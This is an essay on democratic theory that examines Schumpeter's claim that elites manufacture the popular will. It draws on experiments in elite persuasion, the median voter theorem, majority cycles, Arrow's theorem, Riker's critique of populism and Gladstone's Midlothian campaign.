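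Schumpeter thought politicians and interest groups produce the popular will much as firms sell goods. They repeat assertions, stir up pleasant or unpleasant associations, and avoid arguments that might make the audience think critically. Commercial advertising is limited because customers try the product, and he wrote that even a picture of the prettiest girl that ever lived cannot sell a bad cigarette in the long run. Political persuasion has more scope because voters cannot try out a war or compare two trade policies at their leisure, and even after a policy has ended they may not be able to tell what it did.

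Schumpeter argues that political appeals to reason are also distorted. People take in facts and arguments that connect with ideas they already hold, so a politician must first work on those ideas to persuade them. The information they receive is nearly always selective, and Schumpeter calls selective information "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth". He asks readers who think him too gloomy whether they have ever said that some awkward fact should be kept from the public.

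Schumpeter admits in a footnote that the distinction between a genuine and a manufactured will is hard to draw and does not suit every purpose, and that our genuine wants also come from our surroundings, including past propaganda. He relies on obvious cases, such as the desire for shoes. It began partly with shoemakers, yet he counts it as genuine because people now hold it firmly and have tested it by experience. By that standard, a political opinion that started as a party slogan could also become genuine if people kept it after living with its results.

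According to Egidi, a leader can persuade people by setting out his proposals openly and trying to convince them, or by systematically misleading them with emotional associations. Schumpeter writes mostly about the second method, but an elected leader who argues honestly for an unfamiliar policy also creates a new public opinion. It would be odd to call that opinion illegitimate merely because a politician created it.

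### The autocrat's adviser

Ingham sets out the argument from manipulation in the same manner:

- B1: The people do not have control over policy if elites can manipulate their collective will about it.
- B2: If elites can manipulate the opinions of individual citizens, they can manipulate the collective will.
- B3: Elites can manipulate the opinions of individual citizens.
- B4: Therefore the people do not have control over policy.

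This time he rejects B1, the claim that manipulation removes control. His autocrat now has an adviser who can convince him of anything about how a policy affects unemployment. The autocrat still controls the policy, because it goes into force if and only if he wants it. The adviser has a reason to deceive him only because the decision is his. Similarly, lobbyists and parties would hardly spend money on swaying public opinion if voters had no power.

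The autocrat loses control over unemployment. Ingham compares him to someone who manages his own investments on the advice of a dishonest financial adviser. The investor decides what to buy, but the adviser's lies may keep him from retiring when he planned. Likewise, manipulated voters can control economic policy without controlling inflation or jobs, which are what they care about. This is a substantial concession to Schumpeter, whose main complaint was that people get results they do not want.

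If the adviser can make the autocrat want *any* policy that the adviser favours, the case changes again. Policy depends on the autocrat, and the autocrat depends on the adviser, so the adviser rules through him. Ingham therefore gives Schumpeter a better argument:

- C1: The people rule only if they have control over policy and nobody else has control over their will.
- C2: Elites have control over the people's will.
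- C3: Therefore the people do not rule.

Ingham accepts C1, so the argument depends on whether elites have this control, which he distinguishes from influence. Elites influence opinion if what they say makes a difference to it, but they control it only if the public would come to want whatever the elites wanted it to want.

### Letters from legislators

Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, ran an unusually direct test of how politicians affect voters' opinions. Eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest agreed to have letters stating their views sent to randomly chosen constituents. For each legislator, the researchers started with five to ten current issues, such as the minimum wage, marijuana and undocumented immigrants, and used small surveys to pick the four on which the legislator's position was likely to be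 least popular. They then asked voters for their opinions by telephone and dropped the few who already agreed with the legislator on all four.

In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to a random half of 1,146 voters about an issue on which they had disagreed with him or had no opinion. The other half received nothing. A week later, a survey seemingly unrelated to the letters reached 395 of the voters. More than half of those who were sent a letter remembered getting mail from him that year, compared with 20 percent of the others. The second experiment involved the other seven legislators and varied how fully they justified their positions.

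Voters who received a letter stating their legislator's position were significantly more likely to adopt it. Letters with long arguments worked no better than letters that simply announced the position. Voters who learned that their legislator held a view they had opposed did not think less of the legislator. Broockman and Butler conclude that citizens often defer to politicians' judgment, though they add that politicians cannot persuade people of everything or always escape punishment. The legislators were not well known, and Butler said in WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014) that he would expect larger effects from a president or a member of Congress.

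The design is strong because real politicians wrote about real disputes, and voters did not know that anyone was studying the letters. But only 33 percent of voters in the first experiment and 41 percent in the second completed the later interview, and those who did were somewhat older than the rest. The survey came only a week after the letters, so an opinion that lasted until then might have faded by the next election. The experiment also did not arrange for an opponent to write to the same voters with the opposite case.

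Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope reported a related experiment in 2019. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could truthfully tell some Americans that he supported one side and tell others that he supported the other. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard was his. The effect was largest among people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, Trump's admirers and people who called themselves conservatives. The effect among self-described conservatives is hard to reconcile with the view that voters choose leaders to carry out convictions they already have.

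These results raise a problem for Ingham's argument that he does not discuss. His example of how popular control might work relies on officials losing votes when they enact policies that voters oppose. If voters hardly mind such disagreements, or settle them by changing their own opinions, officials have less reason to avoid those policies. Where voters change their opinions, policy would match public opinion only because opinion had followed policy. The problem is limited, since a voter who forgives her legislator for disagreeing with her about marijuana might not forgive him for abolishing her pension. Popular control is probably much stronger on questions like pensions, where Schumpeter also thought voters had wills of their own.

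### Influence, control and competition

None of this shows that elites can make the public want anything they choose. Ingham suggests that voters treat their party's position as a signal. A left-wing voter who hears that her party opposes a complicated bill infers that the bill conflicts with her values. That inference is reasonable only while she believes that left-wing values explain the party's positions. If the party proposed to abolish public schools, she would probably stop trusting it before she turned against public schools.

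Parties can still mislead their supporters a little at a time. Ingham cites an experiment by John Bullock in which Republicans became more favourable to expanding Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, after reading an invented claim that their party supported it. He counts this as limited manipulation, like that which an autocrat risks whenever he listens to advisers. This explanation fits Barber and Pope's self-described conservatives less well, because they followed Trump in a liberal direction. They may have trusted him for reasons unconnected with conservatism, such as loyalty to their own side, and that sort of trust could last despite a lot of inconsistency.

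Even if each party completely controlled its own supporters, no one would control the whole electorate, because the parties favor different policies. The danger is that the parties might agree. Ingham replies that if the major parties united behind a policy with no independent support, one of them or a new party could win votes by opposing it. Elites in a competitive democracy should therefore be no more able to fix public opinion than producers in a competitive market are to fix a price.

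He calls this a conjecture, and it risks becoming true by definition. When no party departs from the others' position and no new one can enter, he concludes that the system is not genuinely competitive. But electoral rules and the cost of campaigns keep new parties from competing in many countries that we ordinarily call democracies. Zaller's 1992 book, as Ingham quotes it, found that the public tends to adopt a view that elites clearly share, and that the most attentive citizens are the most likely to do so. When leaders agree on a question, voters may never hear the argument that would have changed their minds.

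Where parties compete, persuading voters is harder than Schumpeter's comparison with advertising suggests. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on whether contact from American campaigns changes people's choice of candidate. Their best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign made an effort to identify persuadable voters, and when campaigns reached voters long before election day, though these early effects faded.

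The finding of zero persuasion is compatible with the success of the letters because the experiments measured different things. Kalla and Broockman studied which candidate people chose, and by the autumn of an election year most Americans know which party they prefer. The letters changed opinions about policy, often on matters the recipients had thought little about. Leaders can therefore easily shape their own voters' opinions on policy and still find it very hard to win over anybody else's voters. These results are fairly consistent with Schumpeter's claim that the popular will is manufactured, provided the claim is that several rival groups manufacture opinions for different parts of the public.

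### Learning from bad decisions

Schumpeter admitted some truth in Lincoln's saying that nobody can fool all the people all the time. He thought the public often arrives at reasonable and even shrewd opinions if given long enough, but a country may have entered a war by then. Egidi finds in Schumpeter the more hopeful idea that competition between leaders can slowly raise the level of debate and make citizens' wills more definite, although it cannot guarantee that democracy will not decline first.

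That hope requires voters to learn the right lessons from experience. Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), argue that voters often don't, and that group loyalties and recent economic conditions explain elections better than judgments about policy do. In their most famous example, sharks killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916 and frightened visitors away from the resorts. Achen and Bartels estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the beach counties that November, though no president could have prevented the attacks.

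In 2018 Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the claim that shark attacks cost the president's party votes. They compared every fatal shark attack in American history with county results in presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little evidence for it. The New Jersey effect also became smaller and less certain when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and they found similar apparent effects in elections with no shark attacks. A defender of the original finding can say that most attacks, unlike those of 1916, do not ruin a summer's trade, so the long historical record may be a poor test. Even so, one disputed case is weak support for a general claim that voters punish governments for bad luck.

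The broader argument in *Democracy for Realists* does not depend on whether shark attacks affect votes. Voters could still judge four years of economic policy by the last few months before an election, whereas Schumpeter's bridge player sees each mistake when she makes it. If voters do judge policy this way, officials have a reason to produce good news shortly before an election, and much less reason to follow what the public wants on any particular measure.

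## Whether counting votes yields a collective will

Even if every voter had a firm and independent preference, those preferences would have to be combined before anyone could speak of a will of the people. The usual method is to count votes and let the majority decide. Schumpeter remarks in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that this yields only the will of the majority. He describes the will of the people as a mosaic, which a majority cannot represent.

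When six hundred voters outvote four hundred, the four hundred have not changed their minds, so the will of the majority cannot simply be defined as the will of the people. But a defender of the popular will can ask for less than unanimity and look for an option that no majority would give up for any other. Under some conditions such an option exists, and competition between parties leads to it.

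### Five voters on one line

The American economist Anthony Downs described how this might happen in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Five citizens of a town might disagree about how much to spend on parks, with favourite amounts of $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $7 million and $10 million. Each citizen likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of the citizen's satisfaction rises to one peak and then falls.

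The middle voter's favourite, $4 million, wins a majority vote against every other amount. The voters who want $1 million, $2 million and $4 million vote against any larger amount, and those who want $4 million, $7 million and $10 million vote against any smaller one. An option that beats every other one head to head is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. According to the median voter theorem, the middle voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner whenever the options lie on a single line and everyone's preferences have a single peak.

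Suppose two parties that care only about winning now compete for these votes, and each citizen votes for the nearer promise. One party promises $2 million and the other $7 million. The middle voter wants $4 million, which is closer to $2 million, so the party promising less wins by three votes to two. The loser can win her over by promising $5 million, but its rival can then win her back by promising $4 million. Any other promise loses to $4 million, so both parties end up promising exactly what she wants.

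The median voter model is about the best case for a popular will that comes out of counting votes. It doesn't require virtuous politicians or agreement on the common good. Wohlgemuth (2002), in *Schumpeterian Political Economy and Downsian Public Choice*, finds it somewhat ironic that economists who study politics gave up the classical doctrine's flattering picture of politicians, then built models in which competition forces politicians to carry out the median voter's will.

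Still, only one of the five citizens wants $4 million most. The result also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, since it would be the same if the citizen who wants $10 million came to want $100 million. The town has reached a compromise that no majority would vote to change. One could call that a collective will, but only in a much weaker sense than in the classical doctrine.

Wohlgemuth thinks it is a mistake to speak of a single "Schumpeter-Downs" theory, as some writers do, even though Downs said that Schumpeter's analysis was the inspiration and foundation of his whole thesis. He finds that Downs uses just one quotation from Schumpeter, twice, and leaves out what Schumpeter says about leadership and irrationality. Downs's parties take voters' preferences as given, much as a small firm in a competitive market takes the price, whereas Schumpeter's leaders change what people want.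 Schumpeter wrote that in the best instances they present the people with "results they never thought of and would not have approved in advance".

Suppose one party persuades the citizens who wanted to spend $2 million and $4 million that the town needs a lake, and both now want to spend $8 million. The five favourites become $1 million, $7 million, $8 million, $8 million and $10 million. The median is now $8 million, and both parties will offer it. The theorem still holds, but one party created the preference that wins. Downs's model takes voters' preferences as given, so it can't settle whether politicians follow voters or lead them.

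### Affecting policies or electing them

Real parties don't converge completely. Democratic and Republican senators from the same American state vote very differently. But elections might still pull the two parties partway towards the middle, and economists have often assumed that they do.

One reason to doubt that counting votes yields a collective will is that candidates can break their promises. A politician who wants to spend $2 million on parks may promise $4 million and then spend $2 million once in office. The economist Alberto Alesina showed in 1988 that if voters expect this, moderate promises win no votes and each party does what it likes when it governs. Parties keep moderate promises only if they care enough about their reputation at later elections.

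Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, used the US House of Representatives to test whether voters influence candidates' positions or merely choose between them. They begin with a thought experiment in which a coin toss decides every House race in 1992. The districts that went Democratic would then resemble those that went Republican in every respect except that Democrats would be defending them in 1994, with the large advantage that sitting parties have. If candidates moderate their positions to win votes, a Democrat who has to unseat a Republican should be more moderate than one defending a seat, and should vote that way in Congress after winning. If positions are fixed, the Democrat will vote the same way in either case.

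Very close elections are a good substitute for coin tosses. Lee and colleagues used 915 races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat took between 48 and 52 percent of the two-party vote. Districts just above and just below 50 percent were alike in most of the ways the researchers checked, including income, region and the earlier voting records of their representatives. They measured how liberal a representative was using the 0-to-100 scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, bases on about twenty important votes in each Congress.

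A narrow Democratic win raised the score of whoever represented the district *after the following election* by 21.2 points. It also made the Democrats 48 percentage points more likely to win that election, and Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans from comparable districts. The change in party alone would therefore raise the score by about 22.8 points (0.48 × 47.6), slightly more than the whole effect, which leaves nothing to attribute to candidates adjusting their positions. Lee and colleagues conclude that voters elect policies rather than affect them. They got similar results with other measures of voting records, and Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, got the same results with newer methods and elections up to 2012.

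If this is right, the town's parties keep offering about $2 million and $7 million. The count shows that three citizens prefer $2 million to $7 million, but not that the middle voter wanted $4 million, because neither party offered it.

Lee and colleagues caution that their findings reveal little about whether representatives reflect their districts in general, since voters may already have had their influence in the primaries, where each party's supporters choose its candidate. Their test also changes a candidate's chances of winning while the voters stay the same, whereas *How Do Voters Matter?* tests what happens when the voters change. After each census, states redraw House districts, which alters the share of Democrats in them. When that share rose, the district's representative voted further to the left, partly because a Democrat was more likely to hold the seat and partly because individual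 representatives changed how they voted.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A politician might ignore a change in her own electoral security and still notice that she has thousands of new constituents with different opinions. The redrawn districts look like the more direct test of whether policy follows preferences. But a new boundary also changes who votes in the primary, so some of those representatives may have been following their own party's supporters rather than the district's median voter.

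### Majority cycles

So far all the options have been on one line. Without that condition, majorities can contradict each other even though every voter is perfectly consistent. An example in Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, concerns a country at war, which can escalate the war, end it or continue at the present level. Reduced to three voters, it looks like this:

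| Voter | Likes best | Likes next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing voter | Escalate | End | Continue |
| Dove | End | Continue | Escalate |
| Centrist | Continue | Escalate | End |

The all-or-nothing voter and the centrist prefer escalating the war to ending it. The all-or-nothing voter and the dove prefer ending it to continuing it. The dove and the centrist prefer continuing it to escalating it. Each of these preferences has a two-to-one majority, so together they form a majority cycle, and the group has no Condorcet winner. Whichever option the government chooses, two of the three citizens prefer the same alternative.

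It also gives power to whoever arranges the voting. Suppose the chair of a committee with these preferences puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining option. If the committee starts with escalating against ending, escalating wins and then loses to continuing. If it starts with ending against continuing, ending wins and then loses to escalating. If it starts with continuing against escalating, continuing wins and then loses to ending. The chair can get any result by choosing the order, as long as everyone votes sincerely.

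The cycle depends on the all-or-nothing voter. On a line that runs from ending the war through continuing it to escalating it, this voter prefers both ends to the middle, so the preferences are not single-peaked. If this voter ranked continuing second, continuing would beat both alternatives and the cycle would disappear. Yet it is not foolish to think that a country should either fight to win or get out.

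### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the trouble lies with majority voting, and a cleverer rule would avoid it. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids it entirely. He considered every possible method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

- The method must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
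- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must put it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No one person's preferences may always determine the group's ranking.

No method meets all four conditions and always gives a consistent ranking. Majority voting on each pair of options meets the conditions but fails to give a consistent ranking when there is a cycle. Methods that always give a consistent ranking usually break independence.

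The Borda count is the best-known example. It awards points by position, so with six options a first place earns five points and a last place none. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, discusses a case that Mackie uses to defend the Borda count. A caterer will serve a single drink at a university reception. Five guests from the business school rank beer first, coffee second, and then water, tea, milk and pop. Four guests from the law school put coffee first and beer second, and rank the rest the same way. Beer wins by 41 points to 40. Then four teetotal theologians replace the lawyers. They also put coffee first, but they put beer last. The guests still prefer beer to coffee by five to four, yet coffee now wins by 40 points to 25.

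Mackie regards this as a strength. He thinks a sensible method should take account of how much the theologians dislike beer, and that if the independence condition forbids this, the condition is at fault. But Dowding shows that the Borda count does not measure dislike. Suppose wine, gin, whisky and vodka are added to the menu. The business school ranks all of them between beer and coffee, and the theologians rank all of them below beer. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, which leaves the theologians with nothing to drink, although they dislike beer just as much as before and the added drinks had no chance of winning. If the theologians pretended to like beer least of all, coffee would win by 56 points to 45.

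Dowding concludes that the theologians deserve protection because they have a claim that a vote should not override, and that a right would protect them more reliably than any voting method. That seems sensible, and it means our sympathy for them is poor evidence that the Borda count has identified the guests' will.

Arrow's theorem is narrower than people sometimes suppose, because it requires a voting method to handle every possible set of rankings, while a real electorate has only one set at a time. If the electorate's preferences are single-peaked along one line, majority voting works well. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer dictatorship, which meets the other conditions only by ignoring everyone else's preferences.

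Anyone who wants a government to respond to its citizens in all circumstances faces difficulties when no Condorcet winner exists. Ingham explains that a government with any settled way of responding must then do at least one of three unwelcome things: treat citizens unequally, sometimes choose a policy when everyone prefers another, or sometimes drop a policy in favour of a rival just after more people have come to prefer the dropped policy.

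### Several issues at once

A cycle among three options requires a particular set of rankings, but when policies differ on two or more issues, cycles are normal, at least in theory. For example, three councillors must decide how much to spend on schools and how much on roads. Each possible budget is a point on a graph, with spending on schools on the horizontal axis and spending on roads on the vertical. Each councillor has an ideal budget and prefers budgets closer to it. The three ideal budgets form the corners of a triangle.

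If a budget is not on the side of the triangle that joins two councillors' ideals, those two can move it towards that side so that it comes nearer to both ideals, and together they can outvote the third councillor. No budget is on all three sides at once, so for every budget there is a pair who would replace it, and no Condorcet winner exists. If the three ideals fall on a straight line, the triangle collapses and the middle councillor's ideal wins, as in the median voter theorem.

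Larger groups have the same problem. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of voters whose ideals all differ, one voter's ideal can be a Condorcet winner only if the other voters' ideals pair off in exactly opposite directions around it. Ingham points out that even when this happens, an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences can destroy the balance. He compares the reason to trade, where a voter who cares little about roads will give way on them if another voter gives way on schools. The more issues there are, the more such deals a new majority can find.

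Some deliberative theorists reply that discussion can help. List has suggested that people who talk may come to agree on what the dispute is about, even if they still disagree on the answer. Ingham objects that a cycle is still possible when people agree that there are two issues. To rule it out, they would have to come to see the whole dispute as lying on one line. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that discussion moved citizens some way in that direction in a Deliberative Poll, an exercise in which a sample of the public discusses a policy and then answers questions about it. But there was already a Condorcet winner, and therefore no cycle, before the discussion began, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion can remove one.

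### Riker's conclusion

The American political scientist William Riker turned these results into an argument about democracy itself in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). Schumpeter had rested his case on the poor quality of individual opinions. Riker's case works even if every citizen's opinions are complete and rational. By populism he meant the belief that whatever the people want ought to be policy and that the people are free when their wishes are law. His argument runs roughly as follows:

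1. Populism makes sense only if voting can reveal what the people want.
2. Reasonable methods of voting can pick different winners from the same preferences, and no method is obviously the correct one.
3. Even if everyone accepts one method in advance, leaders can control the agenda and voters can misreport their preferences, and the result by itself does not show whether they did.
4. Therefore nobody can say that the result of a vote is what the people want.

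Riker concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". He still wanted elections. In the liberal view he preferred, voters need only be able to remove officials, a power he called "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". Officials who fear removal have a reason to govern competently and to leave people's liberty alone. Mackie writes that Riker's book "approached the status of orthodoxy" among political scientists.

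Riker's argument does not rule out a popular will understood as an objectively correct common interest. Dowding notes that Riker starts by defining the general will this way, as Rousseau did, but then turns to preferences. If a question has a correct answer, votes can be evidence about it, as Condorcet also showed. If three voters each have a 60 percent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98 percent. Riker has no reply to this, but the calculation requires a correct answer and independent voters, and Schumpeter doubted that either condition usually holds in politics.

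Premise 2 is only that methods *can* disagree. In the town with five voters, the Condorcet winner is a natural candidate for what the people want, and it would be stubborn to reject it because another method might have chosen differently. Premise 3 has a similar weakness. Mackie accuses Riker of concluding that we can never be sure a result is free of manipulation because we sometimes can't be. Dowding, who defends Riker on other points, agrees that he sometimes reasons this way. He compares it to being unsure what his wife has just said and concluding that he can never be sure. The strength of Riker's argument therefore depends greatly on how often methods disagree and how often people manipulate them.

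### How often cycles occur

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie argues that cycles and manipulation are not frequent or harmful enough to matter, and that nearly all of Riker's historical examples are mistaken. In the most famous example, on the American Civil War, Riker claims that politicians who kept losing to the dominant Democratic coalition broke it up by making slavery a central issue in national politics, and that the war followed from this arbitrary rearrangement of the issues. Mackie disputes the facts. But even if Riker's account is right, it is odd to call the outcome meaningless, because a voter who changed sides over slavery was expressing an important preference.

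Dowding reports that Riker's school found only about a dozen cases of agenda manipulation in almost three thousand years of politics. Mackie examines each case and argues that the manipulation never happened or that the evidence for it is very weak. Dowding considers this the best part of Mackie's book. Mackie also points out an inconsistency in Riker's argument. To show that a leader manipulated a vote, Riker and the leader must both know what the voters really preferred, but according to Riker's theory, votes can't tell us this.

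Later evidence about elections mostly supports Mackie. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) examined 253 electoral polls in 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. Elections with ranked ballots allow a direct check. In *BallotRank* (2026), all but two of 538 such elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner, as did 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. A primer from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government likewise concludes that virtually all real-world elections have one. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) concludes that American ranked-choice elections almost always elect the Condorcet winner.

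Condorcet winners are less common outside politics. *BallotRank* also used 22,309 polls set up by users of a free voting website, and only 73.6 percent of them had a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) includes rankings from sport and rankings of cities. Overall, 86 percent of its cases had an option that beat all the others, but only 37 percent of the city rankings did. In another 28 percent of the city rankings, some option drew at least one comparison but lost none, and in the remaining 35 percent every option lost at least one. Political elections probably have Condorcet winners more often because there are only a handful of candidates, and most voters place them in much the same order from left to right.

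That explanation also limits what the evidence can show. Voters in these elections chose among a few candidates or parties, while a government chooses among endless combinations of taxes and spending. Nobody can survey citizens about every pair of possible budgets. Ingham therefore thinks that Mackie has shown much less than he claims. Mackie says that laboratory experiments have falsified the theorems about voting on several issues, because groups in the experiments reached stable decisions. But the researchers gave people cyclic preferences to see what a committee would do. The committees reached stable decisions even though a majority would still have preferred something else, so stable decisions don't show that preferences are free of cycles. Ingham seems to be right about this, and the frequency of cycles over detailed policies remains unknown, though the theory suggests that they are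 common.

Even without cycles, a party can win an election when most voters oppose each of its policies. Suppose a Red and a Blue party disagree about taxes, schools and defence, and there are five voters. Two agree with Red on everything. The other three each agree with Red on a different issue and with Blue on the remaining two, so they vote Blue, and Blue wins by three to two. But on each issue, the two Red voters and one Blue voter prefer Red's policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, after the Russian writer Moisei Ostrogorski. Blue is the Condorcet winner, so an election like this would count in Mackie's favour in all the figures above. Blue would still be wrong to say that the people had chosen its programme.

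### Whether removals are arbitrary too

Riker relied on elections to remove bad officials. In a 1986 article, the philosopher of law Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn objected that removals are themselves the results of votes, so if the results of votes are arbitrary, removals are too. An official who may lose office whatever he does then has no reason to behave well. Mackie later made the same objection.

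Dowding replies that Riker used "arbitrary" to mean that a result need not reflect what voters sincerely prefer, not that it is random. The threat of removal works as long as bad officials are more likely to lose than good ones. Suppose an honest mayor has a 70 percent chance of re-election and a corrupt one has a 50 percent chance. Voters will remove 30 percent of honest mayors and keep half of the corrupt ones, but a mayor who wants to stay in office still has a reason to be honest. If both had a 50 percent chance, the mayor would no longer have that reason.

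When majorities cycle over policy, a challenger can always find some programme that a majority prefers to the incumbent's, so no choice of policy makes an incumbent safe. Cycles matter less for theft and incompetence, because practically everybody dislikes them. An incumbent who wastes a fifth of the budget has made nearly all citizens worse off than they could have been, whatever they think about schools and roads. The argument is much weaker for oppression, the other evil that Riker hoped elections would prevent, because officials who oppress an unpopular minority may gain votes by it.

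A vote to keep or remove one official also avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies only to three or more options. In most elections, however, removing someone also means choosing a successor. If 60 percent of voters want the mayor gone but split equally between two challengers, the mayor wins with 40 percent under the common rule that the candidate with the most votes takes office. A runoff between the top two would probably remove the mayor. So even removal depends partly on the voting method, though less often than choices of policy do.

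This defence of Riker works only if election results carry some information about what voters think of their officials. Mackie takes any link between an official's conduct and re-election as support for populism. Dowding disagrees, because he regards populism and liberalism as different interpretations of the same elections, and one can believe that voters punish corruption without believing that they have a collective will about tax policy. That is reasonable, but it requires Riker to give up his broader claim, because the results of votes are not always meaningless if voters can jointly judge that a government has done badly.

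Ingham raises a different objection to the idea of removal. Riker requires only that voters *can* remove officials. A system would pass this test even if incumbents left office only when a challenger won a majority and a roll of a hundred dice came up all sixes. Removal would be possible, but no official would worry about it. The obvious fix is to require that any majority be able to guarantee an official's removal if its members act together.

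Ingham then describes a country that also passes the repaired test. Anyone may run for office, but only members of a privileged class do. They share policy views that most people outside the class reject, and they care more about those views than about keeping their seats. Voters can remove any of them at any time, but the replacement will hold the same views. By Riker's standard these citizens have as much of a veto as any others, but they plainly lack popular control, since policy would not change even if they wanted it to.

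A minimalist could reply that such a country is a democracy, but a bad one. She could also ask why no outsider ever runs, when one could win so many votes. Ingham relies on the same idea in his later article, where he argues that competition stops united parties from imposing their views on the public. His imaginary country has no such competition, although nobody has forbidden it. But this reply again uses the idea of what voters want, because an outsider could win only by offering policies that the others refuse to offer. So Riker can't explain why competition protects citizens without using some of the language he called empty.

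Ingham concludes that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, is a bigger problem for Riker's liberalism than for the direct democracy he feared. In an assembly of all citizens, any majority can vote down any proposal, and we can describe that power without mentioning a popular will. An electorate that just chooses officials has power over policy only if the officials respond to it, and then someone has to say what they should respond to. This is a good point against Riker, but it makes direct democracy look safer than it is. The committee that voted on the war could reject any proposal, yet its chair could get whichever result he liked by choosing the order of the votes.

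## Democracy as competition for votes

Schumpeter built leadership into his definition of democracy. In the chapter after *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, he wrote that a country makes its political decisions democratically if individuals gain the power to decide "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote". He thought political leaders have power for the same reason a committee's chair does, which is that somebody has to decide what people will vote on.

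In the classical doctrine, the people decide the issues and elect representatives to carry out their decisions. Schumpeter reversed the order, so that voters choose who will govern and the winners decide the issues. He wrote that "the role of the people is to produce a government", either directly or by electing a parliament that produces one. A voter who wants lower taxes can still vote for a candidate who promises to cut them, but her vote only helps choose who will set the tax rate.

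Schumpeter compared lawmaking with manufacturing. A clothing factory meets people's need for clothes, but an economist explains what it does by starting from its owner's search for profit. Similarly, he argued, society needs laws, but politicians make them in the course of fighting for office. They fight over a bill because winning will help them defeat their rivals. When Sir Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, defeated the Whig government over its policy in Jamaica, he remarked that "Jamaica was a good horse to start." Schumpeter also noted that British governments usually dropped a major bill if it passed its second reading by only a few votes. Members who disliked the bill could therefore vote for it to keep the cabinet in office, expecting that it would never become law. He allowed that politicians, like businessmen, also have ideals and a sense of duty.

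Schumpeter claimed seven advantages for his definition. They concern how to recognise a democracy, what leaders do in one, and how much voters can expect from their votes.

### Gladstone in Midlothian

Schumpeter's main example of leadership is a British election. By 1879 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservative government had been in office for almost six years, and its diplomatic success at the Congress of Berlin had flattered the public. Schumpeter thought it had every reason to expect another victory. William Gladstone, a former prime minister, had resigned as Liberal leader years before. He now toured Midlothian, the Scottish county where he was standing for Parliament, and roused the country with speeches about atrocities committed by Turkey, which Disraeli had supported against Russia. The Liberal organisation had nothing to do with the campaign, and several party leaders disapproved of it.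 The Liberals won overwhelmingly in 1880, and nobody but Gladstone could then lead them. Queen Victoria, who disliked him intensely, first sent for Lord Hartington, the Liberal leader in the House of Commons, but he told her that she would have to appoint Gladstone.

According to constitutional theory, British voters elect a parliament and the parliament chooses a prime minister. But Gladstone won over the country first, and his party's members then had to accept him. Schumpeter regarded this as an unusually dramatic case of something normal. A prime minister leads a party in Parliament and, once in office, Parliament itself, but may also have a personal following in the country, which helps to bring reluctant colleagues into line. Schumpeter saw it as an advantage of his theory that it leaves room for such leaders, since "collectives act almost exclusively by accepting leadership". In his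 theory, the manufactured will is also a normal part of politics, whereas a believer in the classical doctrine has to regard it as a malfunction.

The theory also has the advantage of explaining what happens to wants people already have. A leader finds a dormant grievance, organises the people who share it and adds something for them to his programme. Gladstone's campaign fits this description at least as well as that of a leader who creates opinion. In 1876, news that Ottoman troops had massacred Bulgarian civilians set off protest meetings across Britain before Gladstone published his pamphlet on the massacres. The historian Richard Shannon, who studied the protests, concluded that popular feeling roused Gladstone more than he roused it. Bad harvests and a trade slump also hurt the Conservatives in 1880, so Schumpeter probably gave the speeches too much credit.

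Fewer than 3,000 people voted in Midlothian, where Gladstone won by 1,579 votes to 1,368. He was addressing newspaper readers across the country, and could do so because the press was free to print what he said. This illustrates a further advantage that Schumpeter claimed, a link between democracy and free discussion. If anyone may compete for leadership by appealing to the electorate, people will usually need considerable freedom to speak and publish. He thought the link was loose, and warned that a democracy might allow less individual freedom than some other regime would in similar circumstances. He added in a footnote that everyone is free to compete only in the sense that everyone is free to start another textile mill.

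### A test for democracy and the problem of weak competition

The first advantage Schumpeter listed for his definition is that observers can use it to tell democracies from other governments. They cannot do this by checking whether a government serves the will and the good of the people, because undemocratic governments have sometimes served both as well as democracies or better. It is easier to check whether politicians compete for votes. Schumpeter illustrated the test with two kinds of monarchy. Britain passes because its monarch must, in practice, appoint the ministers whom Parliament would elect. In the German Empire before 1918, voters elected a parliament, but the emperor appointed and dismissed the chancellor. A country like that fails, even if the people adore their monarch and would vote against any change, because it has no procedure by which a rival could replace him.

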